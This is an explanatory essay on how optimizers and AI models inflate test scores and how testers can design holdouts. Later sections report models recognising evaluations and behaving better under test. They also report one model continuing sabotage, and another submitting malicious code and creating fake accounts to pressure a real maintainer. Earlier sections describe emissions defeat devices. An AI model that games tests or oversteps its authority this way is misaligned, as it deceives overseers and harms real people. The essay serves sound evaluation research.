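With 34 on/off switches, there are 5,984 groups of three and 47,872 combinations of settings within those groups. Random tests cover these combinations less efficiently, but the number needed is still manageable. Thirty-three random tests would miss about 1.2% of the combinations on average, and about 104 would have a 95% chance of covering them all.

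This approach works only if failures depend on a few settings at a time. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in studies of ordinary software from 1999 to 2004, most failures depended on one or two settings, and all or nearly all depended on at most six. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that tests covering combinations of a few settings can find almost as many faults as exhaustive testing while using 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

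Covering larger groups takes many more tests. In another of Kuhn's examples, a pizza menu allows 184,320 different orders. Thirty-two tests cover every pair of choices, but covering every group of six takes 8,330.

An optimizer can use the same arithmetic. A candidate that reads only seven switches can sort the 17 billion settings into 128 equally common groups, as the blur filter did with ranges of widths. That is enough for Gallego's feedback attack, even though the optimizer has almost no chance of guessing any one random setting.

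The optimizer may not need any feedback if every visible test leaves a switch in the same position. Suppose switch 5 is off in every visible test. A candidate can then neglect the half of the 17 billion settings in which the switch is on. Adding more tests could reveal the neglected code only if at least one of them had switch 5 on. Opus's sumcheck kernel had a similar weakness, because all its visible tests used two tables of numbers.

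NIST's studies concern accidental faults, but an optimizer could produce a program whose failures depend on many switches together. For example, a program might fail only when an odd number of switches are on. That condition depends on all 34 switches, but it affects half of the settings, so ten random tests would almost certainly expose it. If a program fails at only one exact setting, a tester is very unlikely to find the failure, but that failure also has almost no effect on the average score. It still matters if the setting is dangerous or users choose it often.

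Neither a covering array nor a random draw can test a property that the tester has left off the list of things to vary. CoinRun's list omits the coin's position, and ImageNet-C's omits whether something hides part of the picture.

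## How do language-model leaderboards and automated search loops fare?

A language model can score too high on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions. This is *exposure*, which requires neither feedback from the test nor a guess about it, and it is the main problem for published question lists. Feedback is the main problem when developers choose among many scored versions of a model, or when a program tunes something against a score it can query.

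### New questions to match the old ones

GSM8K, a grade-school math test, has been public since 2021. To find out whether models had learned its questions, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new ones, called GSM1k. Each new question has its own story and solution, rather than reusing a template with new numbers.

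A lower score on new questions is evidence of exposure only if they are no harder than the old ones. The problem writers therefore looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. The researchers also removed problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

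The new problems closely matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old questions, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. On 1,205 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, and its score on the old test has a margin too. A gap of 8 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, but a single model's gap of 2 or 3 points could be.

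Exposure probably explains part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Practice on similar problems may explain some of the rest. The inflated scores were still informative, since Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

A model with no gap may also have seen the old questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company removed GSM8K from only that model's training data. They suspect that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

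### Five hundred public programming tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. The model succeeds if its fix passes tests that it can't see. But the original fixes and the discussions about them are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. One is that many of its tasks are faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a detail that the task description omits, such as a particular function name. Others check for fixes to other bugs that the description doesn't mention.

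That makes 82 faulty tasks out of 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real progress.

The other reason is exposure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included a correct guess that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

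OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The published example from GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence, because the question contained a hint that could have led a good programmer to most of the repair.

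These examples show that exposure happened, but not how much it raised the scores. The 31 tasks are 6% of the benchmark, which roughly indicates the possible effect for one model, although it may have solved some of them without relying on memorization. Exposure probably helps most on the faulty tasks, where a model has to supply a detail missing from the description.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an automated review found 27.4% of the tasks broken and human reviewers found 34.1% broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

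With 27.4% of the tasks broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the human count of broken tasks, that minimum is 14.4%. Exposure could explain these passes, but some of the broken tests are too lenient, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement.

### Models that recite the next question

Evidence of exposure became much more direct in November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment with four base models, which are models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it answered.

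Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers, though none of these had been in its input. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 80% of the GSM8K questions and 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and it copied a spelling mistake in one of the HumanEval problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 1% of the GSM8K questions and 9% of the HumanEval problems.

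To measure how much such questions raised the scores, the researchers marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised.

ERNIE's published score on GSM8K is 91.2%, and 17.2 of those points came from the 19.9% of questions it didn't recite. It therefore got about 86% of the unrecited questions right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the figures are 97% and 99%. These small differences suggest the corrected scores are far too low, unless the model had also memorised questions it didn't recite. A matched set of new questions, like GSM1k, would help settle this.

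The researchers also repeated a test that changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats these drops as a sign that developers had tuned their models to this kind of task, which would be a form of anticipation. But the changes may have made the tasks harder, and the comparison lacks GSM1k's checks on difficulty.

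Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output also seemed to reflect knowledge of some hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this example alone is weak evidence. A comparison with an earlier model, Kimi-K3, is stronger evidence. While solving tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63, and Kimi-K3 did so on only one.

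### The best of 27 equal models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write their own prompts, so the questions don't come from a fixed list. They vote for the better of the answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model.

Developers can test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before they release one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. If a developer publishes only the version with the highest rating, that rating will usually be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

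If each version gets n votes against opponents of equal strength, its win rate has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard error is about 347/√n, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The largest of 27 independent errors averages about 2.0 standard errors, so after 1,000 votes each, the top-rated of 27 equally good versions looks about 22 points better than it is.

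| Equal versions tested | Average largest error, in standard errors | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Our calculation gives 14, which supports LMArena on the size of the effect when the versions are equally good.

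Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the model developer Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the 17-point difference is within the margin of error. That is true because two identical models with margins of about 21 points typically differ by about 12. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating gains about 6 points on average.

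In practice, the versions differ in quality, so choosing the best one also brings a real improvement. If their true ratings vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner of 27 will appear about 31 points better than the average version, and about half of that gap will be real. This fits LMArena's argument that testing helps developers find their best model, but the published rating is still about 16 points too high.

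New votes can correct this, because the developer chose the version before anyone cast them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test multiple private versions, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the rating also keeps the old votes, the inflation fades slowly. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the inflation remains.

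New votes can't correct for training a model to suit Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues trained one model without Arena data and another with 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts similar to Arena's, the first won 23.5% of its comparisons and the second won 49.9%, but the second did little better on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not apply to human votes. If it does, a higher Arena rating gained this way would accurately reflect what Arena's visitors prefer, but not general ability.

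### Search loops that choose their own winner

An automated search can also choose a winner partly by luck. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five language models improve another model's *harness*, the prompts, tools and other software around it. Each optimizer could see the result of each development case, but only the average score on the validation cases. It saw nothing from the test cases before choosing its final harness.

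In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score during the search. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell whether the optimizer picked a harness that was lucky on the validation cases or the test cases were harder. One way to find out would be to run an untuned harness on both sets, since any consistent difference between its scores would have to come from the cases.

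The validation scores were optimistic, but the average gain on the test was still positive for every combination of optimizer and task. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about a collection of documents, the starting harness scored 34%, and the harnesses that Claude Opus 5 improved averaged between 74% and 78%.

Similar gaps appear on MLE-bench, where AI agents compete in machine-learning competitions. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to overuse of the validation data. But some gap would appear even without overfitting, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that were lucky on the test.

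Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, show how much this luck can matter. They studied programs that automatically rewrite prompts, and measured accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of cases. In 12 runs on detecting toxic comments in six languages, they checked whether each program had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned.

Picking the best prompt and scoring it on the same test data gave it an average lead of 2.1 points over the prompt the program returned. When the best prompt was picked on one half of the data and scored on the other, the lead became −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.1. None of the 12 runs showed a significant loss from using the program's own choice.

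This is good evidence that the programs had not discarded much better prompts, at least for this task and model. It doesn't show whether their validation scores were too high, because a program can pick the best prompt on its list and still overestimate that prompt's performance.

Marchenko and Somov also compared the best gain on each benchmark with what luck alone would produce. On CivilComments, another test of toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points the best would have gained on average if none were truly better than the starting prompt. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, above the 1.4 expected from luck.

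Research agents have also shown little overfitting in ordinary searches. Bertran and colleagues tried their two restrictions on eight machine-learning tasks. A fresh agent given a 32-token summary could largely match the original agent's results. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The successful strategies therefore needed little detailed information about the validation data.

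Ordinary feedback had not made the agents overfit, but they did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the work from a short summary.

A much longer search gives weaker reassurance. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two language models designed for the task of detecting collisions in dashcam videos. The dataset had only 1,500 videos, about 150 of them for validation. The rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.71, so the validation data could separate good designs from bad ones, but the correlation doesn't show whether the data could identify the best of several good designs.

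The program also loaded the wrong data split for 8,730 experiments and evaluated the models on a contaminated test set, an error that no statistical correction would fix. Li reports that people, not the agents, found and fixed this and two other serious errors. The agents could choose what to try next, but they couldn't check whether the program was measuring what it was supposed to.

### New cases are not new conditions

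The holdouts in these loops were mostly new cases of the same task, so they were unlikely to expose a candidate that depended on something all the cases shared. In one OfficeQA run, Claude Opus 5 adapted its prompt to the document collection and added a cheat sheet about the documents' tables. These changes may help with every held-out question about those documents but are unlikely to help much with different documents.

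The model inside the harness is another condition that can stay the same throughout a search. Ursekar and colleagues ran the final harnesses with two models the optimizer hadn't used. On three of the four tasks, every harness kept only part of its gain. On the fourth, the starting harness didn't work at all, so any working harness was an improvement.

Marchenko and Somov's prompts did worse. On Gemma 3 12B, the model used during the search, four prompts brought a significant gain for the group that had started with the lowest score. That group was Amharic for toxic comments and the "verbatim" text type for MultiNLI. The researchers then tried the same prompts on two other models.

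| Prompt | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic, first prompt | +6.1 points | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Amharic, second prompt | +5.5 points | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| MultiNLI, first prompt | +3.2 points | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| MultiNLI, second prompt | +3.8 points | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over, and three of the four MultiNLI results on the other models were significant losses. The losses suggest that the prompts corrected mistakes particular to Gemma, since gains due to luck would probably have produced changes near zero on the other models. With only four prompts and three older models, we can't tell how common this is.

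The prompts improved Gemma's results on comments and sentences that the search had not used, so the holdout was valid for a claim about Gemma. For a claim that these are better prompts for the task, the model is also an evaluation axis, and the search had used only one model, just as some of the GPU searches had used only one prime. Running the relevant prompts on a second model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

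## What happens when the optimized product can recognise the test?

A tester can easily rerun a prompt on a second model, but every run is still a test, and that is harder to vary. A product that can detect when it is being tested can behave one way for the tester and another way for its users.

### More cases of the wrong kind

We can treat the difference between testing and real use as an evaluation dimension with two values, "test" and "real use". Every case in the holdout is a test, but nearly every case the claim covers is real use. The optimizer can therefore predict with certainty which value the tester will use.

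Suppose the blur filter can recognise the tester's computer. There it runs a routine that succeeds on 95% of photographs, and everywhere else it runs one that needs less computation and succeeds on 40%. Even if the tester draws widths at random, keeps them secret and tests only once, the score on 1,000 photographs will be about 95%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Testing a million photographs would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but the score would still be about 95%, far above the 40% success rate on other computers.

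The earlier formula for expected inflation, g·(P − Q), covers this case. P is now the share of test cases that the product treats as tests, Q is the share of real uses that it treats as tests, and g is how much better it does when it treats a case as a test. Expected inflation doesn't depend on the number of cases. For the filter, P is 100% and Q is zero, so the inflation is the full 55 points.

If the filter failed to recognise 100 of the 1,000 photographs as part of a test, the overall score would still be about 89.5%. But a tester who scored those 100 separately would get about 40%, with a margin of 14 points, which is enough to expose the problem.

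### A driving cycle that anyone can look up

Car manufacturers faced a test of this kind for decades. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes how regulators in most countries measured emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed speed profile while the car's wheels turned on rollers. The American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish such cycles so that independent laboratories can repeat the test, which means manufacturers also know its exact conditions.

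Volkswagen had a reason to run its diesel engines differently in the laboratory than on the road. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine cuts nitrogen oxides, a major pollutant, but produces more soot, which clogs a filter. According to a legal complaint by New York State, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000.

Contag and colleagues worked out from the engine software how it recognised a test:

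1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits, which most ordinary trips also met.
2. During the trip, it compared the distance covered so far with pairs of curves. Each pair gave the least and greatest distance that would fit a particular driving cycle at that moment.
3. If the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that cycle for the rest of the trip.
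4. Once it had ruled out every cycle, it switched from the test settings to the road settings.

The software thus treated each trip as a test until it had evidence otherwise. It could mistake many ordinary trips for tests and still pass every real one, so P stayed near 100% even if Q was well above zero. General Motors had used a cruder version in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so when a driver turned it on, the engine switched to a setting that exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. If drivers used the air conditioning for half of their driving, the test would have missed half of the difference in carbon monoxide emissions between the two settings.

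Volkswagen's curves also illustrate an enumerable axis. The earliest software versions Contag and colleagues examined had no curves, versions from May 2007 had five pairs, and versions from 2009 had seven. Several pairs closely matched published American and European test cycles. A laboratory test with a speed profile that matched none of the pairs could therefore have exposed the software.

It wouldn't necessarily have exposed the Fiat 500X. That car's software had separate rules for "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". The homologation rules for cleaning the car's nitrogen oxide trap applied only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, however the car was driven. This was long enough to cover the standard European test, which took about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting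 a laboratory test.

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searches engine software for paired curves. It found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such software, in 406 of 926 versions. In at least 247 of these, the check changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. The results are good evidence that Volkswagen used this design widely, but the program would miss a timer like Fiat's.

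### What cars emitted on the road

Official emissions tests did not reveal Volkswagen's software. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high emissions from its cars on the road. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators then demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second group of settings meant only for official tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't give the average gap between laboratory and road.

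The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models in real conditions. A University of Michigan article reports that about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. These carmakers used their devices openly and claimed that legal exemptions covered them.

A difference between a car's laboratory and road results doesn't prove that the car recognised the test. Real trips can be colder, faster or hillier than the laboratory cycle, and an engine tuned for that cycle may do badly elsewhere without checking whether it is being tested, as Gemini's bucket kernel did.

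Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. Portable instruments measure the exhaust while someone drives the car in traffic, and speed, temperature and slope can vary within set limits. The car's software can therefore no longer recognise the test by matching one fixed speed profile. At first, the road test allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

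Diesel cars approved under these rules have generally emitted much less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier models. But a more demanding laboratory cycle replaced the old European one at the same time, and the Euro 6 standard had already cut the limit from 180 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Manufacturers had also improved their exhaust treatment, and Volkswagen's penalties had shown how expensive cheating could be. Even a manufacturer that had tuned its engines to the old cycle without using recognition software would have had to make them cleaner to pass on the road. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from making the test harder to recognise.

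### The same workload without the recognition

Computer benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison, because a tester can sometimes prevent recognition without changing the work. In 3DMark03, a popular test of graphics cards, a virtual camera followed the same path through each scene every time. The test's maker, Futuremark, found that Nvidia's drivers, the software that controls its graphics cards, recognised parts of the test and did less work than the test required. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) lists eight such mechanisms. One left out the sky just beyond the edge of the camera's usual view. Testers noticed the missing sky when they used a developer version that let them move the camera.

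Futuremark then made trivial changes to the program that left the images and the workload the same. The drivers no longer recognised it, and the score of one Nvidia card fell by 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1% because it divided the difference by the lower score. The score of a card from Nvidia's competitor ATI fell by 1.9%.

This is a nearly direct measurement of g, because the card had to draw the same scenes both times. In June 2003, Futuremark withdrew the charge of cheating in a joint statement with Nvidia (The Register, 2003). For someone buying a card to play games, whether this is called cheating matters less than the fact that the extra speed depended on features of 3DMark03.

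A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can also favour a benchmark. The integer tests in SPEC CPU 2017, published by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), time ten programs, including xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC (2023) published a result for a Dell server and by January 2024 had added a note about the Intel compiler used. SPEC had ruled that the compiler sped up xalancbmk using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", in a way that would help few other programs. It kept the old results for reference but said it would publish no new ones that used this optimization.

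More than 2,600 results now carry the note, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. TechRadar cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimization raised the overall integer score by about 9% on the test of single-task speed and about 4% on the test of throughput with many copies running at once. The overall score is a geometric mean of ten results, so a 9% rise from one program means that program ran about 2.4 times as fast. Removing a 9% gain would lower the Dell server's overall score from 13.7 to about 12.6.

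ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an affected server with a newer one whose compiler lacked the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but slower on xalancbmk. This fits SPEC's ruling, but the processors and servers also differed, so the comparison isolates the optimization's effect less well than Futuremark's does. SPEC's case is also a less clear example of a gain limited to the test, since someone who runs similar XML software might get some of the benefit.

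### When a language model says it suspects a test

Language models can often tell when someone is testing them, and larger models do so more reliably, according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). This *evaluation awareness* affects P and Q, but it inflates a score only if the model also behaves differently as a result. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same would have a g of zero. The paper also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

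The simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) did this on tasks whose instructions or scoring had a flaw that models could exploit. Leading models did write such remarks, but extremely rarely. The count is only a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

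The count also doesn't show whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers have to change the model's apparent belief about being tested while keeping the task the same, much as Futuremark changed its program without changing the scenes. They can add or remove sentences about testing in the model's written reasoning, or adjust its internal activity while it runs, a method called *steering*.

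These experiments have given mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff's finding that adding or removing remarks about testing had little effect on openly available reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on the FORTRESS safety test. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement they measured after training against scheming may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

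These findings needn't conflict, since the models and tasks differed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a steering experiment in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing suspicion of a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, so the ordinary test score had been too favourable in those cases.

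A model can also behave differently during a test without mentioning the test. In one experiment, researchers trained models on invented documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety tests without writing that they suspected a test. In another, researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. It sometimes added them without saying that it suspected a test. A tester who discarded every transcript that mentioned testing would have kept these cases.

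### Tests that resemble real use

The formula also shows that recognition causes no inflation if a model suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use, because P then equals Q. A tester therefore doesn't have to stop the model from suspecting a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe simulated deployments that the models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish from real ones. This result applies only to those models and deployments, but it is more useful than a low count of remarks about testing because it compares simulated deployments with real ones.

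In a 2026 evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude models sabotage attempts that were already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution in interpreting these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Opus 4.7's result could mean that it would also refuse in real use or that it recognised the test, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't show which. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

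### Real people whom the model called simulated

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

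*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its remarks about simulation were therefore a poor guide to why it attacked. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less often.

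If a model attacks more readily because it classifies its targets as simulated, it may behave worse in a test than in real use, in which case g is negative. But a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can also do harm outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in an evaluation as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated.

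XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested, and a lower rate of attacks in the same exercise is consistent with both.

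## How should a holdout be chosen and run against an optimizer?

Before seeing the candidate, a tester should decide what the score will be used to claim and how to draw the test cases. A tester who decides afterwards may, even unintentionally, pick cases on which the candidate does unusually well or badly.

### Write down the claim

The first step is to name the population, such as "all widths from 200 to 4,000 pixels, equally common" or "the photographs our users uploaded last month". This takes almost no effort, but the makers can't make a broader claim later.

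If a product already has users, its logs show which cases matter to them. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes 440 input shapes from the logs of a working cluster and weights its scores by importance. Databricks, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, describes making kernels for the shapes that come up in service. Testing those kernels at an unusual size would reveal little about how well they do their job.

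But logs only record past use, and an optimizer with access to them can list the common values. A tester who cares about both realistic and unusual values should therefore score them separately. Suppose half of all uploads have one of the four standard widths and the rest are spread over other widths. The filter with four fast routines scores 95% on the first half, 40% on the second and 67.5% overall. From the overall score alone, the makers couldn't tell how much worse the filter does on the other widths.

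### Test every value on a short axis

If an axis has only a few values and they all matter, the tester should try every one, as with the three standard moduli. The values don't need to be secret, because the claim covers only those values.

The number of configurations grows quickly when there are several short axes. Four widths, three colour depths and five strengths of blur make 60 configurations, and two more axes with five values each make 1,500. With that many, the tester can use a covering array to check every pair or triple of values in far fewer tests. The tester should also report the worst configuration, because if 59 configurations score 95% and one scores zero, the average is still 93%.

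### Draw at random from a long axis

On a long axis, the tester should write down a distribution that matches the claim and draw the values from it with a random-number generator, since people and language models both pick some numbers more often than others.

Gallego advises avoiding powers of two, and a uniform draw from the filter's 3,801 widths will nearly always do so. Standard sizes come up more often on a shorter axis or with a distribution that favours small values. In those cases, the tester can leave them out of the random draw and test them separately, but has to report the exclusion because it changes the population that the random cases represent.

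### Why 29 draws are better than one

Suppose a candidate fails on a tenth of the population. One random draw misses the problem nine times out of ten, and n independent draws all miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4,

which means 29 draws.

| Share of the population on which the candidate fails | Chance that one draw finds a failure | Draws for a 95% chance |
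|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 299 |

Gallego's experiment had one held-out configuration per task. That was enough to expose kernels that were slow almost everywhere outside the visible tests, but it would usually miss a fault that affected a tenth of configurations.

Each draw has to be a new configuration, so 29 photographs of the same width count as one draw. Testing more candidates also requires more draws. With 20 candidates fixed in advance, the tester needs 57 draws for at least a 95% chance of catching every candidate that fails on a tenth of the population.

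These sample sizes are for finding faults, and estimating a score takes many more cases. With 29 draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 25 points.

More draws often take little time for GPU programs. Gallego's timing procedure runs a kernel 39 times per configuration, so 29 configurations take 1,131 runs, and many of these kernels finish within milliseconds. If each case takes an AI agent several hours, the tester may be able to run only ten. If a candidate passes all ten, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on 26% or more of the population.

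### Gallego's six rules

Gallego draws six rules from the GPU experiment. One is the advice to treat an axis with a short public list of values as already compromised. The other five help testers notice problems that a good choice of values doesn't prevent:

- **Check the instructions for held-out values.** For the repeat runs without disclosures, Gallego used an automatic check that the new instructions didn't contain the held-out values. This costs little, but a word search can miss a hint such as "the next power of two".
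- **Don't rely on prohibitions.** The sumcheck instructions forbade models to build configuration values into the code as constants. Opus's kernel obeyed by reading the value of d from its input, and then branched on it.
- **Search the code, but also run it.** A text search for branches that test configuration values takes seconds and finds the explicit special cases. But it would miss Opus's slow multiplication kernel and Gemini's wrong constant.
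- **Measure performance as well as correctness.** Only two of the 16 failures gave wrong results, so a holdout that checked only correctness would have passed the other 14. Timing takes more care, though. On one task, repeated measurements of the same kernel varied by about 10%, which is more than the 5% improvement that counted as a gain.
- **Find the cause of each failure.** A failure rate alone doesn't separate neglected cases from those where the hardware leaves no room for improvement. Gallego's graders worked through a fixed list of definitions and used the first that applied. The second grader's independent check also exposed a mistake in how the first results had been combined.

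The last rule takes the most work, because someone has to study the code and the measurements for each case. Grading some of the successes is also worthwhile, since auditing only the failures would have missed the four kernels with code for disclosed values.

### AMD's hidden shapes

The chipmaker AMD has used a procedure of this kind. In *AgentKernelArena*, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents speed up GPU programs on 196 tasks and then tested the results on eight new input shapes per task.

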